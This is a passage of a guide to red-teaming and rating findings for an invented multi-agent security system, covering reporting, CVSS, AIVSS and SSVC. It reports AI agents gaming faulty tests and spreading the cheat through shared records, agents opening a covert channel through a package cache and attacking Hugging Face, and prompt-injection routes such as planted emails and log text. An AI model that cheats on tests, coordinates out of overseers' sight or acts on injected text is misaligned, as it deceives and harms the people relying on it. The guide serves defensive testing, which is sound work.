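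*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measures how far an agent's behaviour can depend on other agents. In 17 preregistered experiments, about 20,000 agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which code could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating. Of the agents working alone in the first experiment, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

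Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with the shared record, because cheating neighbours became more common in later rounds, when agents had also seen more honest code fail. In a separate experiment, seeing honest code fail raised cheating by itself.

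These experiments concern cheating rather than outside attacks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments still show that a rate measured on isolated agents can be far too low for the same agents in a group. The invented system's case memory resembles Vaid's shared record, so the team should test with that memory both empty and filled with realistic contents.

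A shared library had a similar effect at Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents that browsed it for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

### Links that nobody drew

A table of links can contain only the links someone knows about. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of two nonprofit research groups, describes how about 1,200 of them came to share a message board. All of them installed software through the same package store, and permission to install packages also let them create folders in the store's cache that other agents could see. Over about five days the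 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The agents were unusual in some respects. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another. But the channel existed regardless of the agents' motives, and it ran through a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose.

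In practice, the team should list everything that two agents share, including caches, credentials and storage, and treat each as a possible link. In the invented system, the intake agent and the investigator both read logs. If the system also logs the investigator's queries, text from a query can reach the intake agent later. The team should add this link to the table as an eleventh row and mark it as untested until someone has tried to send something across it.

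### What "no finding" can mean

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities and that red teaming is particularly difficult when several agents interact. Finding no vulnerabilities therefore never proves that a system is safe, but it can be anything from worthless to quite strong evidence of safety, depending on what the team did.

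It is worthless for the links marked as untested. Some coverage metrics don't distinguish these from links where every attack failed. *ASPIRE*'s metric counts the different vulnerabilities that an attack program found, which suits a comparison of attack programs, but both kinds of link add nothing to the count.

All ten of the invented team's attempts to attack the system through text planted in alerts and logs failed. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 26%, using the exact formula behind the rule of three (the shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few attempts). The ten failures are therefore compatible with a success rate almost as high as F1's.

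The attacks may also have failed because they were weak. The team can check this by running the same ten against a weakened copy of the intake agent, for instance one without its instructions to distrust logged text. If they fail there too, their failure against the real agent is little evidence that its defences work. If most of them succeed, the real agent's defences probably stopped them.

Like success rates, negative results hold only for the version tested, and a small change can make a large difference. In Vaid's experiments, 4 of 68 agents cheated when there was nothing in the record. With one more sentence in the instructions, stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did.

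A negative result is strongest when it doesn't depend on a model's choices. If the team reads the permission settings and sees that the response agent's credential cannot delete accounts, no email can get the agent to delete one with that credential, as long as the settings stay the same and the software enforces them. The result for planted log entries does depend on the intake agent's model, so the team can report that ten attempts failed against the tested version, but not that the agent resists such entries in general.

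### The parts of the report and their readers

Huang's outline for the reporting phase includes a detailed report on each test, strategies for reducing the risk, and a summary for stakeholders. It does not include a statement of what the team left untested, so a team following it should add one. The guide also leaves risk prioritisation and detailed repair plans to other documents, so its users need another method for deciding what to do about the findings.

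A one-page summary serves the person who decides whether the system keeps running and who pays for repairs. For the invented system, it would open with the finding that anyone with an email address can get an employee locked out. It would then cover each of the other findings in a sentence, list the decisions needed and their deadlines, and describe the largest gap in coverage. The gap belongs on this page because the decision-maker may not read any other. ZwillGen similarly reports in plain terms what a realistic attacker could achieve, whom it would affect and which controls failed.

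Engineers need the finding records. ZwillGen sorts its findings into ordinary security flaws, unsafe model behaviour, defects in how the agents work together, and design choices with security consequences, because each kind needs a different response. Sorting them this way saves time in the invented company, since whoever manages credentials can deal with F3 alone, while F1 needs the people in charge of several agents to agree on a change.

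The evidence goes in a separate part of the report, for readers who need to reproduce an attack or dispute a result. ZwillGen keeps the prompts, plans, tool calls, timestamps, logs and configuration changes, along with any changes of strategy during the test.

The part on limits contains the scope statement and the table of links. Whoever accepts the remaining risk has to read it, and the next red team can start from the untested links in the table. An honest list of limits can also improve the test. After METR's investigators told OpenAI in an earlier draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

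### Who may see working attacks

F1's evidence includes an email that locks people out of their accounts. The engineers who repair F1 and the testers who check the repair need that email. The decision-maker and the customers need only a description of the route and the consequence. Restricting the email to a small group has little downside while F1 is open.

The choice is harder after the repair, because other companies may run similar agents on the same model, and publishing the email would help both their defenders and their attackers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the cause and the fix, and to share the exact text privately with the model's supplier and with companies known to be exposed. But outsiders cannot check a claim if they never see the evidence. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version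 to thirty verbatim excerpts to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases.

The evidence for F3 could contain other customers' logs, so the team should stop once it has shown that the credential gives access to them, and keep only what it needs to prove that access.

### The independence of the testers

The problems a red team finds can delay developers who have deadlines to meet, so Reid and colleagues recommend that red teams either work independently of the developers or have incentives that reward real stress testing. Employees know the system better and can start sooner. Outsiders have less to lose from reporting bad news, although a firm that hopes for another contract is not fully independent either.

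Since no arrangement removes every pressure, readers need to know who paid, who set the scope and who could change the text. METR's disclosures are a good model. Its team took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, nothing OpenAI removed was important to the conclusions. It also says that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

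## Severity: how bad a finding is

Severity combines how bad the consequences of a finding are with how easily an attacker can exploit it. The red team rates severity because it knows what each attack required and caused. The rating does not account for how often anyone will attack, so it covers only part of the risk.

Most methods sort findings into four bands, usually Low, Medium, High and Critical. Some calculate the band with a formula, and others match the finding to a written description of harm. Depending on the method, the leaked instructions in F4 are rated High or don't count as a vulnerability at all.

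### What CVSS measures

Security teams have long rated ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports incident response teams, maintains it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification of version 4.0, defines eleven base metrics, and the assessor picks one of a few values for each.

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values |
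|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network, adjacent, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker has to get around built-in security measures | Low, high |
| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on particular conditions in the running system | None, present |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
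| User interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker has to take part | None, passive, active |
| Impact on the vulnerable system (three metrics) | How much confidentiality, integrity and availability the system with the weakness loses | None, low, high |
| Impact on subsequent systems (three metrics) | How much of each any other system loses | None, low, high |

Integrity here means that information is trustworthy, and availability means that people can use the system when they need it.

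The score comes from expert judgement. FIRST grouped about 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 sets of comparable severity, had experts compare the sets, and used their answers to rank them. A lookup table gives each set a score, and a small adjustment places each combination within its set. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. Anyone who publishes a score must also publish the metric values behind it, so a reader who disagrees with the score can see which value to dispute.

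The base score assumes a reasonable worst case across every environment where the software runs. An owner can refine it with further metrics, for example by recording that availability matters more than confidentiality to its business.

### CVSS applied to agents

Rating the vulnerable system and subsequent systems separately suits F1 well, because the phishing email does little harm to the agents. Most of the harm is to the customer, whose finance director cannot log in.

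It is hard to decide where one system ends and the next begins. Under FIRST's rule, a component that works solely for another component belongs to the same system. The invented system's four agents therefore probably count as one vulnerable system, and the customer's accounts as a subsequent system. Another assessor might treat only the intake agent as the vulnerable system and the other three as subsequent systems. Both assessors could reach a sensible score if they follow the attack through to the disabled account. An assessor who stopped at the intake agent would see only an inaccurate summary and rate F1 far too low.

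*SkillVetBench* (2026) suggests how low CVSS scores can be for malicious "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do. The mean CVSS 4.0 base score was 3.57 for prompt injection and 1.84 for data exposure, both in the Low band. The highest mean for any category was 4.54, for memory poisoning. *SkillVetBench* argues that static scoring cannot model attacks that work through instructions. It also proposes a rival scale, and some of the gap between the two scales may come from how far the assessors followed each attack.

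CVSS has other gaps that careful scoring cannot close. One is that it has no field for an attack's measured success rate. Attack complexity ignores how many attempts an attack takes. An attack that has to run several times may get the value "present" under attack requirements, but that value is the same whether the attack works in 30% of attempts, like F1, or once in 200.

User interaction is also hard to score for F1. An employee has to report the email, which is a conscious act and so probably counts as "active", the value that lowers the score most. But the company tells employees to report suspicious emails, so the attacker can rely on someone doing it. CVSS has no value for a user who acts because a security policy tells them to.

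CVSS has no base metric for how long a false entry in the case memory keeps misleading the orchestrator, as in F2. An optional metric covers recovery but does not affect the score. FIRST also puts the number of customers affected, money lost and legal duties outside the scope of CVSS. For F3, which exposes the logs of several customers, the number affected is one of the first things the owner would want to know.

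### The AIVSS formula

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common security risks in web applications, has developed AIVSS, a scoring system for agents. OWASP reasons that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can plan, use tools and remember. In version 0.8, from March 2026, the assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score and adds an uplift based on ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

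| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful |
| Language | Structured input only | Natural language for lookups and questions | Natural language drives actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive decisions |
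| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation | High variation, weak guards |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles or crosses customer boundaries |
| Multi-agent interaction | Works alone | One or two known partners | Complex coordination |
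| Self-modification | None | Can change its own instructions or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The uplift, which OWASP abbreviates as AARS, fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. OWASP sets the first two values close together because a prompt injection is often plain text, which an attacker can reuse with little effort. The mitigation factor is 1.00 if protection is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial and 0.67 if it is strong. Assessors round the result to one decimal place and use the CVSS thresholds to find the severity band.

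In one of OWASP's worked examples, which resembles F1, an attacker sends a message through a customer-facing agent that causes downstream agents to fail. OWASP gives this example a CVSS score of 7.1, a factor sum of 8.0 and a threat multiplier of 0.97. With those values for F1, the uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 2.25. Adding this to 7.1 gives 9.35, which rounds up to 9.4 (Critical). Partial mitigation would lower the score to 7.8 (High) and strong mitigation to 6.3 (Medium).

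The match is not exact. OWASP's attacker has a basic user account, while F1's attacker needs no account but needs an employee to report the email. A CVSS score calculated for F1 would probably differ from 7.1, but with a factor sum of 8.0 the difference would hardly change the result.

### Testing the formula

All ten of OWASP's worked examples end up High or Critical.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
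|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
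| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

By CVSS alone, three of these examples are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. OWASP chose them to illustrate what it considers the core risks of agents, so high scores would be unsurprising. It is more worrying that the formula can produce a high score whatever the CVSS score. Write c for the CVSS score and k for the share of the gap between c and 10 that the uplift fills, which is the factor sum divided by 10, times the threat multiplier. Without mitigation, the score is c + (10 − c) × k, which equals 10k + (1 − k) × c. With a factor sum of 8.0 and a multiplier of 0.97, k is 0.776, and the score is 7.76 + 0.224 × c, which is never below 7.76.

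Each point of CVSS then adds less than a quarter of a point to the final score, and no finding can score below 7.8. Even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0, which means it has no impact, would be rated High. If F4, the leak of some instructions, has a CVSS score of 2.1, like the lowest of OWASP's examples, it gets 8.2, which is one band below an attack that locks people out of their accounts.

How far the formula compresses the scale depends on the factor sum. These figures assume no mitigation and a multiplier of 0.97.

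| Factor sum | Lowest possible score | CVSS needed for High | CVSS needed for Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| 4.0 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| 6.5 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 8.0 | 7.8 | Any | 5.4 |
| 9.5 | 9.2 | Any | Any |

The formula gives reasonable results when the factor sum is low. But all of OWASP's examples have a sum of at least 6.5, and a system of several agents that act on natural language and share a memory will easily reach that.

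The factors also count some things twice. OWASP tells assessors to rate the impact on subsequent systems by everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents. The factors for tools and multi-agent interaction then raise the score again for the same reach. More non-determinism also always raises the score, even though variation in what the models write is probably one reason why 42 of the 60 attempts in F1 failed.

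The factors can change little even when a repair removes most of the harm. Suppose the owner requires an analyst to approve every lockout. If the analyst pays attention, this stops nearly all of F1's harm. But autonomy falls from 1 to 0, the factor sum from 8.0 to 7.0 and the score from 9.4 to 9.1, which is still Critical. Only the mitigation factor can move F1 to a lower band.

That factor has the opposite fault. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which caps it at 6.7, so a single judgement keeps any finding below High. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, which rules out Critical. If the owner installs a filter that catches some forged notes and calls it partial mitigation, F1 drops to 7.8, below the 8.2 of an unmitigated F4.

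The choice of version matters as well. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol through which AI agents make payments, rated 48 threats with version 0.5. That version took the average of the CVSS score and the factor sum, then applied the two multipliers. Only 8 of the 48 threats reached High. One of them, in which planted text misleads the shopping agent before the user approves a payment, had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5. It scored 7.2 under the old formula and would score 9.4 under the new one. The replay of an old payment authorisation went from a CVSS score of 8.9 down to 6.3, because the average can pull a serious flaw down if few factors apply. Version 0.8 cannot do that unless the assessor also claims some mitigation. F1's values give 7.3 under the old formula and 9.4 under the new one, so its band changes although nothing about the system has.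 (One of the ten factors also differs between the versions, so these conversions are approximate.)

### OWASP's replies

OWASP's own text has answers to some of these problems. Most importantly, assessors should score the factors separately for each finding. They don't have to give F4 a factor sum of 8.0, since the leak involves no action, no tool and no second agent. OWASP scores this way in some of its examples, giving the supply-chain attack a 0 for language because that attack works through code.

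Suppose the team gives F4 a full point for language and half a point each for non-determinism and opacity. The factor sum is 2.0 and the score is 3.6, which is Low. That is the right rating, but it depends on the factor values the team chose. With a CVSS score of 2.1, a factor sum up to 2.0 makes F4 Low, 2.5 to 6.0 makes it Medium, 6.5 to 8.5 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. The lower the CVSS score, the more the factors can add to it, so they have the most influence over the findings that look least serious. The factor definitions also describe the agent more than the flaw, so a busy assessor could easily fill in the table once for the whole system and reuse it for every finding.

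It is easy to score a factor half a point too high, and OWASP seems to do so in its own goal-manipulation example. An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals, and OWASP gives self-modification a full point because the assistant updates them. But OWASP's definitions reserve a full point for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Half a point, for an agent that can change its own instructions, would be more defensible. That would lower the example's score from 7.1 to 6.7, which is Medium. *Beyond the Mandate* is stricter and reserves this factor for agents that can change their own code, instructions, settings or policy while running.

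OWASP also tells readers to go by the band and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. This is sensible, and it means the difference between F1's 7.8 and F4's 8.2 can be ignored. But it does not help an owner whose findings all fall in the top two bands.

AIVSS scores should never be averaged, because they are ordinal, which means they rank findings but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. An owner who averages one Critical and three Lows gets a reassuring number that describes none of the four findings. The AIVSS formula has a similar problem because it adds ten ordinal ratings. It treats the step from no memory to session memory as equal to the step from one fixed account to limited switching, though nobody has shown that they are equal.

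OWASP defends the mitigation factor by pointing out that it defaults to 1.00. An assessor may use 0.67 only for validated measures that work consistently under real conditions. OWASP calls the 0.67 floor provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. Until then, a team that uses AIVSS would do well to report the unmitigated score and add a mitigated one only after a retest. Otherwise the owner can get a Critical finding downgraded by overstating how well a planned filter will work.

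If the uplift is much bigger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises the owner to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before patching the flaw, because the danger comes mainly from what the agent can do. This advice is more useful than the scores, and a team can apply it by going through the ten factors without calculating a score.

### How far assessors agree

CVSS scores often vary with who does the scoring, although a formula should at least give everyone the same answer. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of vulnerability with version 3.1. The users disagreed about attack vector, user interaction and scope (which version 4.0 replaced with the separate impact ratings). Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave a different severity than they had the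 first time.

The 68% is the share of participants who changed at least one of their four ratings, not the share of ratings that changed. If the changes were independent, each rating had about a one in four chance of changing, which is still high for people rating the same vulnerabilities twice. At that rate, the chance of a participant changing none of the four is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 0.32, which matches the 32% who changed none.

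The inconsistency had more to do with unclear metrics than with the assessors' experience, though 30% of participants had never read the CVSS documentation. Most participants (85%) called CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. These results are for version 3.1, and version 4.0 may be more consistent, at least on scope.

AIVSS leaves more room for disagreement. Its users make the eleven CVSS judgements, then ten about the factors and two about the multipliers. Even OWASP departs from FIRST's definitions in its worked examples. For the cascading failure, it rates attack complexity as high because the attacker needs to know the system's internal logic, but FIRST tells assessors to assume the attacker has that knowledge. For goal manipulation, OWASP rates user interaction as active because the attacker has to hold a conversation, but the metric covers only people other than the attacker.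 Correcting that mistake would raise the CVSS score above 2.1 and weaken OWASP's most striking example of a harmless flaw becoming a High.

Different scoring methods also disagree. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats to LLM systems with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's general risk rating, an older method unrelated to the AIVSS formula. OWASP's method usually gave the higher severity and rated six threats Critical, while CVSS rated none Critical. When a supplier and a customer disagree about a severity band, they should first check that they used the same method and version.

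### Rating by consequence

The alternative is to describe what an attacker can achieve and give each description a band. Microsoft does this in its *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click a link, it is Important, the next band down. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is. It gives no severity rating to content problems, such as hateful or misleading text, and decides only whether they are in scope for investigation.

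Microsoft does not consider extracting a system's standing instructions (F4) a vulnerability. F3 falls outside the AI tables because the flaw is just that the investigator's credential is too broad. Microsoft rates flaws of that sort, such as badly configured storage, by its ordinary rules for disclosed information. Neither decision requires a view on opacity or non-determinism.

F1 is harder to rate. An employee has to report the email, so on a literal reading F1 requires user interaction and is only Important. User interaction presumably lowers the band because users often don't click. Here, though, reporting the email is part of the company's security procedure, and more careful employees make the attack easier. The literal reading therefore rates F1 too low for a system whose job is to read what people report.

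F2 fits Microsoft's descriptions poorly too. The attacker changes a note, and nothing happens until the orchestrator closes an alert days later. It is debatable whether that counts as a privileged action on someone's behalf. Microsoft wrote its classification for its own products, so an owner with an unusual system should use the same approach but write new descriptions.

Descriptions are coarse, and two people can read the same sentence differently. The rating also doesn't improve when an attack's success rate is cut from 30% to 3% if the consequence stays the same. But when people disagree about a rating, they argue about facts the owner can check, such as whether the response agent can disable a director's account. With AIVSS, they could instead be arguing about whether an agent deserves 0.5 or 1 for context.

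### The bands of the four findings

The red team in the invented example rates each finding by its consequences. It agrees on the severity descriptions with the owner before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

| Band | What an attacker can achieve |
|---|---|
| Critical | Make the system act against a customer, from outside and without any access |
| High | Hide an intrusion or read another customer's data, but only together with a further step |
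| Medium | Disrupt a single case in a way that staff would notice and undo |
| Low | Learn something about the system without gaining any power over it |

The team then places each finding and records what would change its mind.

| Finding | Band | Reason | What would change the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Critical | Anyone with an email address can get an employee locked out; 18 of 60 attempts worked | Proof that no lockout happens without an analyst's approval |
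| F2 | High | One false note can hide later attacks, but the attacker still has to carry them out; 9 of 60 attempts worked | Evidence that a note about one customer closes alerts for others |
| F3 | High | The credential opens other customers' logs, but the team had to borrow it | A way for an outsider to steer the investigator |
| F4 | Low | The instructions contain no passwords, and no safeguard depends on keeping them secret | A secret in the instructions, or a safeguard that fails once attackers know them |

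The team keeps F1 at Critical but notes in the report that the owner might rate it only High, because an administrator can restore an account in minutes. That would be a good argument if lockouts happened at random, but the attacker chooses the victim and the moment. A criminal impersonating the finance director may need only an hour in which the real one cannot log in. The same email also works against every customer whose accounts the response agent can disable.

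F2 is rated High but is close to Critical. OWASP's memory-manipulation example scores 8.9, 0.1 below Critical, and its attacker is an employee with high privileges. F2's attacker only has to send an email, which would raise the CVSS score, and with OWASP's factor sum of 7.5, a CVSS score of 6.2 is enough for Critical. The team still rates F2 High because a false note does no harm until someone carries out an attack for it to hide. The chain of F2 and F1 includes such an attack, a lockout whose alert the orchestrator dismisses, so the team rates the chain Critical. It keeps F2 itself at High so that the record for F2 describes what that weakness does alone.

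F3's rating is uncertain because the link between the log store and the investigator hasn't been tested. If text planted in a log can steer the investigator, an outsider could read other customers' logs without stealing a credential, and F3 would be rated Critical. The team writes this next to the rating because an owner who sees only "High" would have no reason to pay for testing the link.

F4 is rated Low only because someone read the leaked text. The team's test exposed part of the instructions, but the team checks the full version for passwords, internal addresses and rules that work only while attackers don't know them. If a line such as "never disable accounts on the protected list" is those accounts' only protection, that weakness is more serious than the leak, and the team should test it as a separate finding.

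## Priority: which findings come first

A finding's priority is its place in the order of work. It depends partly on severity, but two findings in the same severity band can warrant different priorities. The red team rated both F2 and F3 High, yet an attacker can exploit F2 with an email, while exploiting F3 requires a credential, which the team had to borrow. F2 also hides other attacks. But one person can fix F3 in a day by narrowing the credential's permissions, while fixing F2 might take ten days because it means changing how the orchestrator stores and trusts its notes.

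A quick repair can deserve to go first even if its finding is less harmful. Suppose one engineer has to repair both F2, which takes ten days, and F3, which takes one, and each finding causes the same expected harm, h, for every day it stays open. If the engineer starts with F2, it stays open for ten days and F3 for eleven, for a total harm of 21h. Starting with F3 reduces the total to 1h + 11h, or 12h. More generally, if t is the number of days a repair takes, doing A first adds t_A × h_B of harm because B has to wait, while doing B first adds t_B × h_A. A should therefore go first if h_A/t_A is larger than h_B/t_B. F2 would have to do more than ten times as much harm per day as F3 to go first. Nobody can measure h precisely for findings like these, but an owner can often tell whether a factor of ten is plausible.

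### More flaws than anyone can fix

By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the recorded flaws.

Fixes are not keeping up with the flaws being found. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Some of those 4,866 may have fixes on the way, so these counts alone are not enough to judge the maintainers.

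Even flaws that criminals already use stay open for a long time. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), down from 38% the year before. These figures come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, cited in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software. When CISA applied its newest rules to one large federal agency, about 1% of the open flaws needed repair within three days, and over 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

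### Whether low exploitation rates apply to prompt injection

Leaving most flaws for later is reasonable if attackers will never use them. One reason they don't is that exploiting a typical flaw from a scan or assessment takes circumstances that don't occur in normal operation, according to *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) from FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use.

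The red team has already exploited F1 under realistic conditions. The attack is only a few sentences of text, which a criminal can reword for another company in minutes. Attackers presumably use far more than 1.4% of the flaws that, like F1, have a working exploit that is easy to reuse.

Attacks may be rare, because a criminal has to guess that agents read the company's reported emails and has to gain something from a lockout. Many ordinary flaws are also easy to exploit, but nobody bothers to attack the products that contain them.

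Most of the evidence that would settle this is missing. CISA's catalogue lists flaws by public identifier, so it wouldn't include a weakness in one company's own arrangement of agents, which has none. A successful attack might also go unrecognised, because the log would show the company's own agent disabling an account. The 1.4% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that someone will use F1. FedRAMP requires cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence to the contrary, which seems a sensible default here.

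### The branches of SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) prioritises vulnerabilities with a decision tree instead of a score. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. The university's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) publishes example trees for different users. The tree in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* has four branches and is for organisations deciding how soon to install a fix.

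**Exploitation.** The assessor picks "active" if there is reliable public evidence of real attacks. "Public proof of concept" applies if exploit code is public or the method is well known, and "none" applies otherwise. F1 and F2 get "public proof of concept" because prompt injection is well known. F3 gets it too, because anyone who holds the credential can simply query the logs. CISA (2022), in a guide to its own version of SSVC, advises assessors to date this answer because it can change quickly.

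**Exposure** can be small, controlled or open. F1 and F2 are open, because CERT/CC's examples of open exposure include email servers and the company cannot stop strangers from sending email. F3 is controlled, which covers services with some restrictions on access, including weaknesses that an attacker can reach only through another weakness.

The assessor answers "yes" to **Automatable** if attackers can reliably automate the first four steps of an attack: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and triggering it. A single effective barrier is enough for a "no". F1 gets a "yes" because a program could collect the names of finance directors, have an LLM write the notes and send the emails. An employee still has to report the email, but company policy makes that likely. F2 also gets a "yes", at least for a general note about a security exercise. A note about a particular server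 would require inside knowledge. F3 gets a "no" because the attacker needs the credential first.

**Human impact** combines harm to people's safety with harm to the organisation's mission. When harm to safety is negligible, the impact is low if the organisation can still perform its essential functions, even badly, and medium if one of them fails. A high rating requires real harm to people's safety, and very high means catastrophe or the failure of the whole mission. The team rates all three findings medium because it regards reliable response (F1), detection (F2) and keeping customers' data apart (F3) as essential functions of a security company.

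| | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Public proof of concept | Public proof of concept | Public proof of concept |
| Exposure | Open | Open | Controlled |
| Automatable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human impact | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Outcome | Scheduled | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| Outcome after a confirmed real attack | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Scheduled |

From most to least urgent, the four priorities are "immediate", "out-of-cycle", "scheduled" and "defer". For an "immediate" fix, the organisation may even pause its normal operations. An "out-of-cycle" fix is made at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary, and a "scheduled" fix is made during regular maintenance. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that "defer" means doing nothing for now, and that many organisations will still want to fix such flaws within perhaps 90 days.

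### Why a Critical finding can come out as scheduled

The tree gives F1, which the team rated Critical, the same priority as F3, which is awkward. Of the tree's 72 combinations of answers, 42 lead to "scheduled". Only three lead to "immediate", and all three require active exploitation. A red team tries to find weaknesses before attackers do, so its findings will rarely qualify for "immediate". An owner who reads "scheduled" as "not urgent" would be putting off the fix until someone is harmed.

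A lockout at an ordinary company also counts for little in the impact branch. If one customer is a hospital and the response agent can isolate machines on its wards, harm to patients could raise the impact to high, and F1 would become out-of-cycle.

CISA's own tree can give a different answer from the same facts. It replaces exposure with technical impact, meaning how much control the attacker gains over the vulnerable component, and considers how much government bodies and critical infrastructure depend on that component. F1 gives the attacker partial control. If the response agent performs an essential function for at least one government or critical infrastructure customer, F1 gets "Attend", which means repairing it sooner than the standard timeline. If the agent only supports essential functions, F1 gets "Track", which means repairing it within the standard timeline. CISA does not allow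 "unknown" as an answer, so the assessor has to make the most reasonable assumption from past events, of which there are few for attacks on agents.

CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages users to fit the decision process to their needs but advises them not to change the branches or their definitions. The invented company therefore keeps the tree's four branches and changes one outcome. A weakness with a known method, open exposure, an automatable attack and medium impact becomes out-of-cycle instead of scheduled. That moves F1 and F2 ahead of F3. The company made this change before the test, for the same reason it agreed on the severity descriptions in advance.

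Neither tree considers the effort a repair takes. CISA recommends recording whether a fix exists and how disruptive it would be, but this information doesn't affect the tree's result. The calculation with h and t has to come afterwards, to order findings that the tree ranks equally.

### The AIVSS version

The online tool *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* implements AIVSS-SSVC, an SSVC variant of AIVSS, the scoring system for agents. The user marks each of ten agent-specific risk factors as present, absent, uncertain or not yet evaluated, and links known vulnerabilities to those factors. The tool discards the absent factors, then sorts what remains by factor status and then by CVSS severity.

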